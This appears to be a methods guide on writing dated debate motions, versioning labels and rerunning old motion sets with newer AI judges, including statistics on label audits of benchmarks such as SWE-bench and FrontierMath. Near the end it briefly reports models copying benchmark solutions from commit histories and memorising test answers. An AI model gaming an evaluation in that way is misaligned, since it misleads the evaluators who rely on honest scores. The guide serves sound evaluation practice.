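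Adding a year would not protect the peanut motion from new evidence, so the rewritten version refers to one trial instead. "Assigned" makes clear that the comparison is between the groups as assigned, since some parents may not have followed their instructions, and "at age five" gives the time of measurement. A later trial could not change what this one found, although a retraction or a reanalysis could. The rewritten claim is narrower, and it tests knowledge of a paper more than judgement about medicine. For most purposes, the original motion with a yearly review is the better choice, because its answer is unlikely to change.

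The date in the Pluto motion is the date of the definition. The phrase "under the definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted" establishes whose usage applies, and the date distinguishes that definition from any later one. The phrase "of the solar system" matches the definition's scope. The motion can stay in the present tense because Pluto will not soon meet the definition's requirement that a planet clear its neighbourhood.

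### Common mistakes with dates

The word "currently" can make a motion ambiguous even when the motion names a dated source. An example is "According to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2022*, India is currently the world's most populous country." In that edition, China has the largest population in 2022 and India in 2023. The motion is therefore false if "currently" refers to the year of the edition and true if it refers to the year of a debate held in 2026. Metaculus requires absolute dates because a reader ten years later may be unable to tell what period "after the opening of this question" covers.

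Attaching the date to the wrong part of the sentence is harder to notice. "In October 2026 the IMF ranked India's economy above Japan's" gives the date of publication but not the year measured. The IMF's October 2026 figures put Japan ahead for 2026 and India ahead for 2027, so either label, true or false, is defensible. Similarly, "in 2021" in the Inspiration4 statement is correct for the flight, but a strict judge could reject the whole statement because the results came later.

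Naming the source is not enough if it changes its figures without issuing a new edition. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a guide to another prediction market, describes a dispute over whether a very large earthquake would occur before August. A user proposed settling the market soon after the US Geological Survey reported a qualifying earthquake, but the agency routinely revises its seismic data, sometimes within hours, so the early figure was open to challenge. The agency first put the July 2025 earthquake off Kamchatka at magnitude 8.0 and later raised it to 8.8. A motion that it exceeded 8.5 "according to the US Geological Survey" would have changed from false to true while the page's address stayed the same. Stating when the team read the figure and keeping a copy of the page solves this problem.

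Finally, a date can give away the answer. An exact date such as "27 January 2026" suggests that something happened that day. If only the true motions in a set have such dates, a judge can score well without following the debates. Carro and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same year in both statements of many pairs, including the two about Frontier. A team whose motions are not paired can date them all to the first day of January or July, and should check that true and false motions mention specific dates equally often.

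### How rewording a date changes a model's answer

Two phrases that mean the same thing to a person may affect a model differently. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Walat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested six models without search on reworded versions of 3,000 questions. The original questions were based on old *New York Times* articles, and each ended with a year. The study moved a phrase such as "in 2019" to the front of the question, replaced it with "five years ago", or removed it.

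| Model | Correct with the year stated | Correct answers lost with a relative date | Correct answers lost with no date | Relative change in accuracy with the year first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | +4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.2% | 27.9% | 46.1% | +3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8% | 41.0% | 48.9% | +0.6% |
| Jamba 1.5 52B | 38.5% | 29.1% | 39.5% | +3.5% |
| Command R+ 104B | 40.4% | 34.3% | 40.3% | +0.7% |
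| GPT-4 | 43.3% | 29.7% | 46.9% | +2.9% |

The losses with a relative date exaggerate the overall effect, because they exclude questions that a model got right only after the rewording. A second test on 1,000 new questions avoids this. Changing a relative date to an absolute one raised accuracy from 31.9% to 39.2% for Command R+, from 27.4% to 35.7% for Gemma 2 and from 32.3% to 42.2% for GPT-4. These gains of seven to ten points are as large as many accuracy gains from debate. Putting the year first added at most another 1.7 points, and it lowered Gemma 2's accuracy by 0.2 points.

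Walat and colleagues also changed the year to a wrong one while keeping the original answer as the reference. With a ten-year shift, scores fell by 44% to 70%. Some drop is expected, because the correct answer often changes with the year. The remaining matches with the original answer are more worrying, because they suggest that models often answered without using the year. Some of these answers may still be right, for instance if the same person held an office in both years. The reported scores for one-year and ten-year shifts are identical for five of the six models and differ by 0.1 points for the other, so one set may be a copying error.

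The models gave the correct year for 53% to 77% of major historical events, but the exact day for only 13% to 56%. A motion's reference date should therefore be well away from the date its answer changed, unless the motion is meant to test a fine distinction.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none took part in a debate, where the two sides would probably keep mentioning the date. The results still support writing the year in full and using identical wording for every judge. If one team writes "in 2021" and another writes "five years ago", a difference between their judges may come from the wording. The year that "five years ago" refers to also depends on when the debate is run, so the phrase doesn't tie the motion to a fixed date.

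### Recording the label

Designers of databases that track history distinguish valid time, the period in which a fact was true, from transaction time, the period in which the database contained it. When a fact changes, the old entry stays in the database with an end date.

The two invented teams from the first section show why a motion set needs both. The first team labelled "India is the world's most populous country" false in March 2021, and the second team corrected the label in November 2026. The full history has three rows:

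| Answer | Held in the world (valid time) | Stood in the record (transaction time) |
|---|---|---|
| False | No known end | March 2021 to November 2026 |
| False | Until April 2023 | Since November 2026 |
| True | Since April 2023 | Since November 2026 |

For a debate held in July 2024, the third row gives the correct answer for that month, "true", and the first row gives the label the experimenters would have used, "false". If the second team had overwritten the label, nobody could work out why a judge who answered "true" in 2024 had lost the point.

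The second team then gives the motion a date, which makes it a new version. A complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | POP-001, version 2 |
| Motion | On 1 July 2023 India had more inhabitants than mainland China, according to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2022*. |
| Answer | True |
| Valid time | 1 July 2023 |
| Transaction time | Since 5 November 2026 |
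| Label date | 5 November 2026 |
| Figures | India 1,429 million; mainland China 1,426 million |
| Archived source | Copy of the UN data file, with download date and checksum |
| Ties | Equal figures make the motion false |
| Missing source | Use the archived copy; withdraw the motion if that is lost too |
| False side last true | 1 July 2022, in the same edition |
| Next review date | 5 November 2027, or sooner if the UN corrects the 2022 edition |
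| Checked by | Initials of two people |
| Change from version 1 | Added the date, source and edition; replaced "the world's most populous country" with a comparison with mainland China |

The label date and the start of the transaction time are the same at first but can differ later. If two people check the motion in November 2027 and find nothing wrong, the label date moves to 2027, while the transaction time still begins in 2026. Any change to the wording creates a new version, even if the answer stays the same, because of the effects Walat and colleagues found.

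The checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If a later team computes it again and gets a different result, the file has changed. A web address alone cannot reveal such a change, since an agency can replace the figures on a page without changing the address.

A review of this motion should take only a few minutes. India's census results could show that the UN's estimates for 2023 were wrong, but the label would stay the same because the motion names the 2022 edition. If the census put India's 2023 population below mainland China's, however, a debater on the false side would be right about which country had more people but still wrong about the motion, so the team should withdraw it or write a new version.

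## Re-running an old motion set with newer models

When a new model comes out, a team may want to know whether debates between copies of it lead judges to the truth more often than earlier debates did. The easiest way to find out is to rerun an old motion set and compare the result with the published score. But some of the facts may have changed since the first run, so the difference between the scores may reflect changes in the world as well as in the models.

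### The procedure in order

The team should recheck the labels before it sees any new verdicts, because the verdicts could influence which labels it doubts.

1. Freeze the original set. Save the motions, labels, prompts, transcripts, retrieved passages and verdicts, including the verdicts without a debate, and never edit these files again.
2. Recheck every label. Two people work separately and see neither the verdicts nor the old label.
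3. Mark each motion as unchanged, changed or disputed, using a rule written down beforehand. For example, a third person could decide when the first two disagree, and a motion would count as disputed if no two of the three agree on an answer.
4. Publish the result as a new version with a list of changes, using the record format from the previous section, and keep the old version available.
5. Run the new debates. Rescore an old verdict only if the judge faced the same question then as now.

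Hiding the old label guards against a known bias toward suggested answers. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared people who labelled objects in photographs with and without a suggested answer. On some collections, people who saw the suggestion chose it more often, while on others the effect was weak or absent. Checking a motion is a different task, but hiding the label takes almost no effort.

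The last step depends on why the label changed:

| Reason for the new label | Example | What to do with the old verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The team recorded the wrong answer | A misread figure in a UN table | Rescore it with the corrected label |
| New evidence about a fact that stayed the same | Whether keeping peanuts from infants prevents allergy | Rescore it and report the original score too |
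| An event after the old run | India passes China in population | Keep the old label for the old verdict |
| New wording or a new definition | A date added to the motion; Pluto in 2006 | Do not rescore it; hold a new debate |

A judge who rejected the motion "India is the world's most populous country" in 2021 was right, even though the motion has since become true. Avoiding peanuts did not protect infants in 2010, however, so a judge who accepted that it did was wrong at the time.

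### An example with 100 motions

Suppose a team held debates on 100 motions in 2023 and runs the same set in November 2026 with newer debaters and a newer judge. The team rechecks the correct answers and finds that 88 are unchanged, eight have changed and four are disputed. All eight changed because of events after the first run.

| Motions | Number | Earlier system, old labels | Newer system, old labels | Newer system, current labels |
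|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Changed | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Disputed | 4 | 3 | 2 | Not scored |
| Total | 100 | 80 (80%) | 76 (76%) | 78 of 96 (81.3%) |

The newer system scores four percentage points lower than the earlier one on the old labels. On the motions whose answers have not changed, it scores higher, at 81.8% compared with 79.5%. It gave the current answer to six of the eight changed motions, and those six answers count as wrong under the old labels.

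#### A lead of two motions

The reversal shows that the first ranking was unreliable, but it does not establish that the second is correct. Both systems faced the same 88 motions, so only those that one system got right and the other got wrong can show which is better. Suppose the newer system alone was right on nine motions and the earlier system alone on seven. If the systems were equally good, each of these 16 motions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of nine to seven or more uneven would occur about 80% of the time.

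This calculation, the exact version of McNemar's test for paired results, gives a p-value of 0.80. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the newer system's lead is −6.6 to +11.2 percentage points.

Any other split would also be inconclusive. With totals of 70 and 72, the split that most favours the newer system is two to nothing, which gives a p-value of 0.5. If the systems kept disagreeing on 18% of motions, the team would need about 2,800 motions for an 80% chance of detecting a lead this small. The earlier system's four-point lead on the old labels is also inconclusive, with a p-value of at least 0.29.

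#### Which score to use

| Question | Score | Earlier system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can another team reproduce the published result? | Original labels, all 100 motions | 80% | 76% |
| Which system does better at the same task? | The 88 unchanged motions | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| How often is the system right today? | Current labels, 96 motions | Needs a new run | 81.3% |

A team that repeats the earlier experiment with the same models and the original labels should get about 80%. If it doesn't, the prompts, the software or the scoring has probably changed. The newer system's 76% is useful mainly to teams that want to reproduce it.

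The earlier system has no score for present accuracy because its verdicts date from 2023. Scoring them against current labels would give 71 of 96, or 74.0%, but would penalize the system for failing to predict later events. The team has to run it again to find out how it performs today. The newer system's present accuracy could be from 78% to 82% if the four disputed motions turn out to have answers.

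To find the debate gain, subtract the judge's score without a debate from each of these scores. Suppose the earlier judge was right on 62 of the unchanged motions without a debate and the newer judge on 69. In that case, debate added eight correct verdicts in the earlier system and three in the newer one. The newer system would score higher because its judge was more accurate to begin with, even though debate helped it less.

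### Why checking only the failures favours the new model

Checking every label takes time, so a team may be tempted to recheck only the motions that the new model "fails". In the example, the newer system contradicts 24 of the old labels. The team rechecks those 24 and finds six of the changed motions and two of the disputed ones. It corrects the six, removes the two, and doesn't check the other 76 labels.

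Those 76 include two changed motions on which the newer system gave the old answer. These verdicts are now wrong but still count as correct, as do the two that match the labels of disputed motions. The score is 82 of 98, or 83.7%, instead of 81.3%. The extra 2.4 points are slightly more than the newer system's lead on the unchanged motions.

Checking only the labels on motions the newer system failed can raise its score but not lower it, even if the check is worthless. If the team tossed a coin for each of these 24 labels and changed the ones that came up heads, the score would rise from 76% to about 88%.

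Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. Retesting only the cases where the two tests disagree is called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against using it to revise results.

In the guidance's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A reliable third test then settles the nine disagreements and shows that the new test is right in eight of them. Revising the results to match raises the agreement to 99.5%. But the new test is right for only 96.4% of the people, because both tests are wrong for seven of the people on whom they agree. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate also requires checking at least some of the cases in which the tests agree.

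The effect can be large in AI benchmarks too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. About half of them come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that other researchers had since relabelled. On these, the best of 103 models scored 62.5% with the original answers. Accepting the corrected answers as well raised its score to 70.5%, but the model still received credit for matching wrong labels. Guo then left out images with no suitable label and accepted only objects that were really in the image. This correction raised the model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the confidence interval for that rise included zero. Because the second comparison excluded some images, the two gains are not exactly comparable.

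The questions that models get wrong are still a good place to start looking for bad labels. Guo counted 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set as wrong, but the share was 61% among the images that all 66 models in one group got wrong.

A team that cannot check everything should also check a random sample of the motions on which the new system matched the label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) compares flagged and unflagged items in a similar way. Its method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, and uses the results to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Because most items are unflagged, even 3% can be a large share of the total errors. If the method flagged a tenth of a set, a quarter of the mislabelled or subjective items would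 be among those it had not flagged.

For 100 motions, sampling is hardly worth the trouble. At 20 minutes of work per motion, checking all the labels takes about 33 hours.

### Corrections that benchmark makers have published

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark that tests whether models can choose the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 of its 4,917 items without knowing which sense was the old label or which one the models had chosen. Under a rule fixed in advance, an item stayed only if at least two reviewers chose the same sense. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

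The researchers released the result as a fixed version and will publish any corrections under a new version number. They scored the same model answers against each set of labels, which separates the effect of better labels from that of better models. Even with 4,861 items left, paired tests could not distinguish the three best model families.

The weakness of the correction is how items were chosen. An item went to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label, so the review could not find errors that GPT-5.5 shared. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this favours language models. They checked whether model families not used in the selection also gained, but this guards only against favouring GPT-5.5 in particular, not language models in general. The review screen also highlighted senses that the models or earlier annotators had found plausible,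 which could have influenced the reviewers.

Epoch AI, a research organization, corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath openly. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow a human review. Readers knew not to rely on the old scores in the meantime. A month later, the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, with a link to the first version.

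According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the audit addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, and their ranking stayed similar. These results do not show whether the correction was even-handed, because checking only the problems the models failed could have produced the same results.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the full set. The audit gives no error rate for the other 362 tasks. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tests. Auditing only failures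 did limited harm here, since OpenAI used the audit as a reason to stop reporting scores and did not publish corrected ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, but withdrew the recommendation when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The estimates may differ because "broken" is a broader category than "unsolvable". Either way, a full audit before the recommendation would have revealed the problem.

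### What dropping motions does to a set

Comparing systems only on unchanged motions can shift the balance of true and false labels, because claims that something has happened often go from false to true and seldom back. Suppose half of the 100 motions in the example were originally labelled true and half false, seven of the eight changed motions went from false to true, and two of the four disputed motions had been labelled true. The unchanged motions would then include 47 true and 41 false ones, so a judge who always answered "true" would score 53.4% on them, compared with 56.3% on the 96 undisputed motions with current labels.

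*RePOPE* (2025) corrects POPE, a test that asks models whether an object appears in an image. The corrected set no longer has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and *RePOPE* warns that accuracy on it may be biased. If updated answers leave a motion set similarly unbalanced, a debate team can report accuracy on true and false motions separately and average the two figures, so that a judge who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

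Dropping the changed motions can also make a set easier, because those are the motions on which a judge's memory is most likely to be out of date. The judge may already know most of the remaining answers, which leaves less for debate to add.

The team can check this against the first run, whose labels were right at the time. In the example, the earlier system was right on ten of the 12 dropped motions (83.3%) and on 79.5% of the rest. If anything, the dropped motions were slightly easier for it, but 12 is too few to be sure. The team should make the same comparison with the verdicts given without a debate. It should also compare the topics of the dropped and remaining motions, since a set that has lost most of its political motions is no longer a good test of how well debate works on politics.

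Strict filtering can have a much larger effect. Guo selected 5,735 ImageNet images that most of the models had got wrong, and then kept only the 444 that showed nothing but the labelled object according to two separate relabellings. The accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to 44%. Removing wrong labels accounts for part of the rise, but the filter also removed correctly labelled images that show several objects, which are often harder to classify.

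The team can replace dropped motions with new ones on similar topics, but it has to run the earlier system on the new motions too before including them in the comparison.

### Archived documents or live search

If the debaters can search the web, the evidence they find may change between runs even when the labels do not. The team can give both systems the same archived documents or let them search the live web.

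The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Jeong and colleagues' system, Tool-MAD, scored 5.5 to 11 percentage points higher on its four test sets when one debater used live search than when both used the Wikipedia collection. A team that changes the search tool and the model together cannot tell which one caused a difference in scores.

An archive keeps the evidence the same, so it suits comparisons between systems. It should hold a whole collection as it stood on one date, because newer debaters will search for things beyond the pages that the first debaters quoted. The team also needs a search program that it can keep. The labels should be correct for the collection's date, and the prompts should give that date as the current one.

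Newer debaters' training data may cover events later than the archive. For example, a debater trained on data up to 2025 may claim that India's population has passed China's but find no document in a March 2021 archive to support it. A motion that specifies a date, such as one about the two countries' populations on 1 July 2020, avoids this conflict.

Running the motions with live search measures how well a system performs now. The team has to check the labels on the run date and save each query and page with the time of access. To compare two systems this way, the team should run both within the same few days.

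Debaters with live search may also find the test's answers online. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. A team that has published its motions should block the pages that contain them and check the search records for those pages.

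If the budget allows, the team can run the newer system with both search methods. The difference between its scores on the unchanged motions is then an estimate of the search method's effect.

### A checklist for readers

A published result from an old motion set should include:

- the version of the set, the label date and the run date
- the number of unchanged, changed and disputed motions
- who rechecked the labels, and whether they could see the verdicts or old labels
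- whether they also checked labels that the new system had matched
- both systems' scores on the same motions, with a paired test or interval
- the judge's accuracy without a debate on those motions
- the date and source of the debaters' evidence

If the team checked only the new system's failures, the corrected score is probably too high. Readers who see only scores on the original labels cannot tell whether a drop in score came from the system or from the labels.

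### When to retire a set

A motion set is no longer useful for comparing systems when too few unchanged motions remain to detect a difference that the team cares about. With 88 motions and systems that disagree on 18% of them, the team can reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points or more. Another sign is that a judge gets nearly every motion right without a debate.

Models may also have learned the labels. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. Matching wrong labels can be another sign that a model has learned them. Land found one model that matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. A model trained on old data would also match outdated motion labels, so it should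 be compared with models that have a similar training cutoff.

A retired set should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results, but it should carry a prominent warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" at the top. It also says that Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so readers know not to compare scores from before and after that date.
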